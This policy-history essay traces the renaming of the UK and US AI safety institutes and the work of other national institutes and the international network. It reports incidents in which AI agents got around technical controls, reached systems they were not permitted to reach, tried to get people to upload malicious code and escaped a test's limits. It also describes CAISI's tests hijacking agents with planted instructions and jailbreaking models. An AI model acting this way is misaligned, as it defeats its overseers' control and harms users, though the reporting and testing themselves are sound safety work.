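The institute advises the rest of government on controlling AI agents. In summer 2026, its own agents went beyond what their operators intended, as did agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan described the incidents at all three together and said that agents had got around technical controls, reached real computer systems they were not supposed to, and in some cases tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated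 and published the results, and then began to restrict internet access, monitor its tests in real time and strengthen the isolated environments in which agents run. Narayan thought that existing good practice, with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents.

Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Its own budget is less clear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports £500 million of new money in that autumn's Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. But the £500 million also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it can go to testing frontier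 models. A further £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan goes to AI biosecurity and to a team that would respond to incidents involving AI agents.

### Why ministers changed the name

Kyle gave economic growth and national security as his reasons for the change. Commentators also cited the Paris summit and relations with Washington, but there is less evidence that these played a part.

The growth motive is plain from the press release, which has "unleash growth" in its title. A month earlier, the government had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for building up the British AI industry and using AI across the economy. Kyle argued in the written statement that none of this would be possible unless Britain dealt with the risks. In his view, people would use AI more if a security institute gave them confidence in it. That argument supports having an institute, but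 it doesn't obviously explain the new name. In an earlier letter to Onwurah, dated 29 January and sent sixteen days before Munich, Kyle (2025) had set out the growth plan alongside the government's steps "to ensure AI safety", so he evidently saw no conflict then between growth and the word "safety".

National security explains more of what actually changed. The institute's new or closer partners were the Home Office, the defence laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Kyle said that the AI capabilities most important to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and the hacking results of 2026 suggest that he was right about the direction of the trend. He also told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no evidence.

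Earlier in the week of the Munich speech, Britain declined to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris, objecting that the text lacked "practical clarity". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the refusal as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards innovation with little regulation. The refusal and the institute's renaming came within days of each other and both moved away from the language of ethics, so a common motive is plausible, but a government could easily have taken either decision without the other.

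Many observers also suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington. eWeek described Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as turning towards business and closer to American AI policy. The best evidence may be the exclusion of "freedom of speech". There was little need for it, since the founding paper had not listed that subject for early tests, but the new Trump administration would have welcomed it. However, none of Kyle's three documents gives American policy as a reason. Britain also dropped "safety" almost four months before the United States did, so any American influence came from the administration's attitude rather than its example.

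### Critics and defenders of the narrower remit

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the AI industry, objected to the military connection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that frontier models have security flaws and that an enemy might extract the sensitive data used to train them, so using them in defence could make a country less safe. She feared that the British institute would examine such systems superficially and approve them before they were ready. Evaluation, in her view, "must be insulated from industry partnerships". The Anthropic agreement made this last concern somewhat more credible. The British institute's public findings since then have not been lenient towards the companies. It said that the December 2026 results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as a "Critical" cyber risk. However, much of its work for a defence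 laboratory is likely to stay secret, so outsiders will be unable to judge it.

Others regretted the loss of the broader idea of safety. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, described a move from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and security threats. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the change even more narrowly, as a move to cybersecurity, although the remit also included biological weapons and child abuse from the first day.

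The work on bias is a more serious loss. Testing an unreleased model for discrimination requires the same early access as testing whether it can help with weapons, and the institute is the part of government that has this access. A programme that supports solutions to bias is not a substitute for this testing. If a frontier model treats some groups worse than others, Britain is now more likely to find out after companies and public bodies have started to use it.

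Supporters of a narrower remit could point to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. A year before the renaming, it had complained that "apocalyptic concerns" about AI were exaggerated and that cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation deserved more attention, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. Kyle's priorities were similar, except that he kept loss of control on the list. Supporters could also argue that a small institute should spend its time on what others cannot do. University researchers can study bias in any model once it is public, but testing whether a model can help with weapons requires a government, as ministers had argued in 2023. That would arguably have justified doing less work on bias, but not ruling it out.

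### The law that did not come

Labour had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The planned bill would have changed the institute far more than the new name did. According to press reports summarised in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it was meant to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with its own management and some distance from ministers. Soon after taking office, Kyle assured executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that the bill would focus on large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

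As late as January 2025, the government told the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation and that it would "shortly" consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. The statute might therefore have made the institute permanent without giving it the power to demand models from developers.

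A month later Kyle relaunched the institute in Munich, and the press release did not mention the bill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP in April 2026, Narayan (2026) favoured regulating nearly all AI "at the point of use", so that a medicines regulator, for instance, deals with AI in medicine. This leaves open what to do about the few general-purpose models covered by Labour's promise. In a House of Lords debate that June, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, which considered the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In November 2026, 22 months after the promise to consult, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

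If anything, the institute has moved closer to ministers rather than to arm's length. Kyle "instructed" it on what to test, and in July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In September the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This closeness can be useful, as when Burnham read the directors' warning aloud to MPs a day after they sent it. Parliament has had more difficulty reaching the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July for a meeting, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then given a date when its members would be away.

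### The position in late 2026

The summer's incidents revived discussion of legislation. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan for an update after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

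The government chose to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore using the bill against AI risks, including loss of control, and would look at how to report serious incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary", Narayan added. A week later the government tabled an amendment.

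Accounts of that amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations and consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile account, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refuse. Both could be right, since a broadly worded clause may do little until ministers write the regulations. Even on Smith's reading, the powers cover a developer as a critical supplier only once an energy company or data centre relies on its model. They would presumably not cover an unreleased model with no British customers, which is the kind the institute most wants to test.

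Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass it. By then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had asked for much more. Its list of ten gaps includes mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on companies' internal use of models before release, and protection for whistleblowers. It also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

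Burnham took up some of these ideas on 30 November, but as matters for international agreement. He called for four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He hopes the G20 countries will adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards, which goes well beyond its 2023 and 2025 mandates. At home he set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute, but he did not announce a law requiring them to do so.

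On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that no country could pass a law regulating frontier AI on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. According to Constantin, he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, days after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had said such testing should become the norm. Officials worried that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

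They disagree about what companies would do if Britain passed such a law. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law, so if the two markets are otherwise similar, the EU's stricter rules account for only about four percentage points. The figures also include models that were released late rather than withheld. This is weak support for Reynolds's fear as it applies to ordinary customers. The institute is more vulnerable, because it needs models before they go on sale, and a company could stop providing them without losing any British sales. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned in November that this early access was already under threat, even though Britain had no such law.

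## The United States drops "safety" from its institute, 2025 to early 2026

On 3 June 2025, almost four months after Kyle's speech in Munich, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American institute went through more upheaval than the British one before its renaming. It lost its director in February, and for a few weeks it looked likely to lose most of its staff.

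### From the revocation to Paris

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In explaining the cancellations, he attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told three advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The review presumably covered US AISI. The advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

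Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, according to Dastin of Reuters. She had helped to write Biden's order (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), so her departure under a new president was not very surprising. The director of NIST had already left at the start of the year.

Institute staff did not attend the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled their trips, along with those of other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two officials from the White House science office.

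Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and using AI to create jobs. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also criticised the European Union's "massive regulations", and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration.

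Business groups and free-market researchers welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift", and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of European-style precaution. But Vance had also promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". He objected to safety as a reason to regulate, and a body that tested AI for national security could still fit into his programme.

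### Cuts that mostly did not happen

Eight days after the speech, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". That was roughly one in seven of NIST's approximately 3,400 employees. The administration was targeting federal workers on probation, which usually lasts for the first year in a job. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new. However, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) said that officials had not yet settled the final number.

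The Commerce Department ultimately dismissed 73 NIST employees on 3 March, about 15% of the number first reported. Axios (2025) found that 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act, a subsidy programme for semiconductor manufacturing, and that none were technical staff. Neither Axios nor Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) mentioned any dismissals at the institute.

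Lutnick may have contributed to this. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted "light-touch" American standards that the rest of the world would adopt. The institute's defenders also chose arguments that the new administration might accept. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security "immense". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China".

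NIST's scientists kept their jobs but still faced political pressure. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach them and their outside partners. Whitford saw a risk that the directive would affect how NIST studies and evaluates powerful AI systems.

### Lutnick's statement, task by task

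Lutnick's explanation for the new name, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), is hard to follow. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The following day Paulo Carvao, who writes on AI policy at Harvard, called the language "somewhat contradictory", though he otherwise took the announcement as a commitment to standards with a change of emphasis (Carvao, 2025).

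The complaint also described US AISI poorly. The institute had no power to limit anyone, its standards were voluntary, and none of the areas it tested in 2024 concerned political speech.

The list of tasks that follows is clearer.

| Task | Before June 2025 | In Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Safety, security and testing | Kept, with the emphasis on security |
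| Voluntary agreements with developers | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Kept for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Joint work with security agencies | A taskforce on national security testing | Kept |
| Comparing American and adversary AI, and tracking the use of foreign AI | Not in the founding announcement | Added |
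| Finding backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not in the founding announcement | Added |
| Resisting foreign regulation and ensuring US "dominance" of standards | Not in the founding announcement | Added |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Listed | Missing |
| Test environments for researchers | Listed | Missing |

Most of the technical work survived, including cooperation with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, which began under Biden. US AISI had founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to organise that cooperation, and NIST reports that under CAISI the taskforce grew to include more than ten agencies by May 2026.

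Lutnick had less to remove than Kyle because the American mandate had never included Britain's long list of social harms. The clearest loss is work on distinguishing real content from AI-generated content. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Kelly had made watermarking part of her vision for the institute in March 2024.

Loss of control is a less obvious omission. Biden's order had named the ability to evade human control as one sign of a dangerous model. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but in mid-2025 it was much easier to demonstrate that a model could write malicious code than that it might escape human control. Lutnick did ask for tests for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. CAISI could still report an American model that deceived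 its testers, but he had not asked it to look for one.

Of CAISI's added tasks, representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology conflicts most with testing. Foreign regulators could use an alarming finding about an American model to justify the rules CAISI is supposed to oppose. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and asked it to "enhance" American innovation. Standards agencies often have to work closely with industry, but these duties give CAISI more reasons to withhold unfavorable findings about American models.

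He made all these changes by announcement, and CAISI stayed inside NIST.

### What the Action Plan added

On 23 July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints much of the text with comments by its researchers. The plan assigned CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI would also help intelligence agencies and others collect information on foreign frontier AI projects.

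The work on dangerous AI abilities also grew. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that CAISI would lead evaluations with agencies that specialise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Lutnick had not named radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons in June. None of this gave the centre new powers over companies. The law firm Steptoe found that most of the plan's safety measures were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations.

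NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. On the same day, Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI with "ideological agendas" and said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

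Brookings, a Washington think tank, thought this itself sounded like censorship from above. Caleb Withers of CNAS raised the more practical problem that people disagree about what counts as ideological bias, and that a model cannot advise on future weather trends without some climate science. The British government had told its institute not to focus on bias, while the American government told its centre to test for one kind of bias, and only in Chinese models.

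### The tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because the models' weights are public.

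In November CAISI evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on November 6, and it published the results in December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the percentage of tasks solved by models from both developers. DeepSeek V3.1 was the best of the three DeepSeek models, and gpt-oss is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
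|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
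| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Lutnick said the DeepSeek report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His claim is fair for hacking, where the best American model solved about 30 percentage points more tasks than V3.1, but wrong for general knowledge, where the gap on one benchmark was about one point. V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and OpenAI's open model on six. Kimi, which came out after Lutnick spoke, beat every American model in the table on one mathematics benchmark.

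The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models as agents and tried to hijack them by planting malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. This difference matters when choosing a model for an agent that will read emails or web pages.

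The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. This result doesn't establish that the American models would resist other techniques. A year earlier, public jailbreaks had mostly worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For the censorship test, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The Kimi evaluation used more questions and better shows the effect of language. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

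CAISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and presented this as part of a rapid spread of Chinese AI. Its December figures make that spread less alarming. A month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. This means gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1.

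Representative Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek report would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support some caution about DeepSeek's models, but they aren't evidence about foreign AI in general, because CAISI compared only Chinese and American models.

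The centre also worked on subjects other than Chinese models. By February 2026, NIST was listing work on the science of measuring AI, an initiative to help the next generation of AI act securely on behalf of its users, and a set of evaluation practices from the international network of institutes.

### Why the administration changed the institute

The administration's desire for growth and deregulation best explains the new name. Vance's speech, Lutnick's promise to innovators, and the Action Plan's chapter on removing "red tape" all support this explanation. But this motive explains little about the institute's new tasks, since the institute had no regulatory powers and was not holding companies back.

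Competition with China explains much more of what Lutnick added. Three of the six tasks in his statement concern adversaries or foreign governments, and Trump had made "dominance" the aim of AI policy in January. Pressure also came from Congress, where the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" in April and quoted an American AI executive who put the US lead at about three months. Competition with China probably also best explains why the administration kept the institute at all, because judging Chinese models takes people who know how to test them.

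Hostility to "censorship" and to work on bias appears in nearly all the main texts, from Trump's order of 23 January to Vance's speech, Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan. This changed the institute's own testing of American models very little, because its 2024 tests had not covered bias. It mainly affected NIST's risk framework and companies that sell AI to the government.

Trump also wanted to undo Biden's work. He revoked the 2023 order before his administration had a detailed AI policy of its own, and the Action Plan refers to Biden's "dangerous actions". This motive fits the timing and the new name, but on its own it would have been a reason to close the institute, which had no statute to protect it, rather than rename it.

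### Continuity or a change of priorities

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the announcement. Carson called it the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and asked lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority. The group also traced NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI back to Trump's first term. It had campaigned against the cuts in February and had good reason to present the centre as something Republicans could support, though Carson's description could still be accurate.

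By July, Carvao (2025) had become more critical, describing the renaming as a choice between two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability and the other putting innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all".

Carson's reading fits what a company would have noticed. It could still sign a voluntary agreement, CAISI would test for many of the same dangers, and there was still no penalty for refusing. Carvao was right that the priorities had changed. The institute's public reports in 2024 covered the dangerous abilities of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while those in late 2025 covered the weaknesses of DeepSeek and Kimi. But he was rather generous to the old institute, which had never published its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and could not hold either company to account.

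By May 2026, NIST had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with American companies to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

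## What other governments and the international network did, 2024–2026

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names while pursuing economic growth. Most other governments with the same growth policy did not, which suggests that the policy was not the reason for the change. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore all wanted AI to strengthen their economies, and all four still had AI safety institutes in the second half of 2026.

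### Eight bodies compared

| | Name | Main work | Legal basis | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Guides and benchmarks, with a growing amount of testing | Cabinet strategy; housed in a public agency | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Policy research and model evaluation | A provision in the country's AI framework act | None of its own |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research and evaluation | Government decision | None |
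| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Research on how to test AI systems | Government designation of a university centre | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | Coordinating research at partner institutions | Government programme | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Testing, and advice to regulators | Government decision | None |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Coordinating the evaluation work of existing state bodies | Government decision | None of its own |
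| European Union | AI Office | Supervising developers of general-purpose models | Commission decision and the AI Act | The Commission can investigate and fine |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator in the table. It has never had "safety" in its name, although the Atlantic Council (2024) noted that one of its units was dedicated to safety.

France also never used the word "safety", at least in English. It created INESIA two weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, but the institute's name is poor evidence of French priorities because the French *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. The name may therefore not be an early example of the British change.

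South Korea gave its institute the strongest legal basis of the seven countries. Its AI framework act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, but the science ministry enforces the duties the act places on companies.

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute, groups AI safety institutes by how they work. It links Britain and the United States with testing by the government's own staff, the EU and France with laws and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea with practical guidance that draws on open-source tools and outside researchers. It calls for Japan to combine the best of all three.

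### Japan: a growth policy with a safety institute

Japan shows most clearly that a government can pursue a growth policy without dropping the word "safety". The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) sets the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". In April 2026 officials proposed almost the same purpose for the safety institute itself. It would have the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI and so make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use it. This proposal ties the institute to growth more closely than Kyle ever tied the British one.

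Japan's AI Safety Institute was set up in February 2024. Twelve ministries and five public research and technology bodies take part in it, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes that it issues no fines or approvals. The institute was very small for its first two years. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies, compared with more than 200 at the British institute. The Cabinet Office said that, for lack of people and money, the institute could not evaluate models itself, did not look for backdoors, and mostly wrote guides for companies.

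In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to expand Japan's AI safety institute to the British level of 200 people. At the same time, she promised more than ¥1 trillion for AI. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion for the institute, about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. The officials' roadmap sets lower staffing targets of 60 within a year and 100 within three.

The institute has since measured how well models could develop attack code. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, against 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports these scores, along with memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. Under the draft plan, the institute would check such partners' new products for dangerous uses.

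The Japanese mandate has therefore moved towards security, as the British one did, but still covers the older subjects. The institute is building safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan, and the eight working groups include one on bias and one on disinformation, neither of which was on Kyle's list.

Cyberattacks also pushed Japan's government to revise its policy quickly. It reviewed its AI plan after only about six months, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). Under the 2025 AI law, the state can only investigate, guide and advise, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) explains. In November 2026, a government working group proposed requiring companies that offer powerful models criminals or terrorists could misuse to take safety measures and report to the state. Penalties would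 apply only to companies, including foreign ones, that ignored a reporting duty or an order (日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026)). Japan was thus drafting binding rules without renaming its institute, whereas Britain had renamed its own and shelved its bill.

### Canada and the late adopters

Canada is a similar but weaker example. In June 2026, its government published an AI strategy with C$2.3 billion in spending, according to *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026). *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the same strategy included C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses.

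In 2024 Canada and Britain formed a "Science of AI Safety Partnership". When they renewed it in October 2026, they called it a partnership on "AI security" (UK Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026), but the Canadian body joined it as a safety institute. The two governments plan to share information on the risks of frontier models, partly through intelligence channels, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

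Canada also wants an international "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, though so far this is only a proposal. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, raised it with other G7 governments in September, and Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)).

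In November 2025, Australia announced an AI Safety Institute. It used the word "safety" even though two close allies had dropped it from their own institutes' names, Britain nine months earlier and the United States five months earlier.

### The international network

On 21 May 2024, the day companies made their Seoul commitments, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to form a network of their institutes. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) said members might develop tests together, share information about models and monitor incidents. It also called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", linking safety with growth well before either renaming.

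The United States had a large part in deciding which governments joined the network. In September 2024 its secretaries of commerce and state confirmed that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy were not members, although they had signed the statement, and neither was India, which set up its own institute soon afterwards.

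The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November. At the meeting, its backers put more than $11 million into research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). Members also presented their first joint test, in which several institutes evaluated the same model and compared results. Reports on a second and third joint test followed in July 2025.

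In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The two leading members explained the network's purpose differently. Ministers argued in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, and that adoption brings jobs and new businesses. The American centre, CAISI, wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus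 Areas* (2026). NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although the centre did not get that name until seven months later.

The new name describes the published work fairly well. In February 2026 the network listed practices its members agreed on for automated tests, along with questions they had not settled. In July it completed its first guidance, on the automated evaluation of large language models (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026)). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice:

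- decide what the test is for, then choose benchmarks that fit
- record the settings used to produce and score answers, so that others can compare results
- keep adjusting prompts and tools until the test measures what it is meant to measure
- keep proper logs and check them for faults

Shared testing methods would make institutes' results easier to compare and help a small institute reuse a larger one's results. The British and American hacking scores for the same Claude model in 2024 were not directly comparable. Individual members of the network have also taken up harder questions. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help an attacker. INESIA advised evaluators with little time to start by asking which decision their results could change.

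None of this gives an institute access to a model. The guidance does not bind governments or companies, and the network has no inspectors of its own. Members may privately share findings about unreleased models or incidents, as the Seoul statement suggested they might, but their published work is mostly about methods.

### From Safety to Action to Impact

The summits that gave rise to the network also dropped "safety" from their titles, though for different reasons.

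| Summit | Title | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Serious risks from frontier models |
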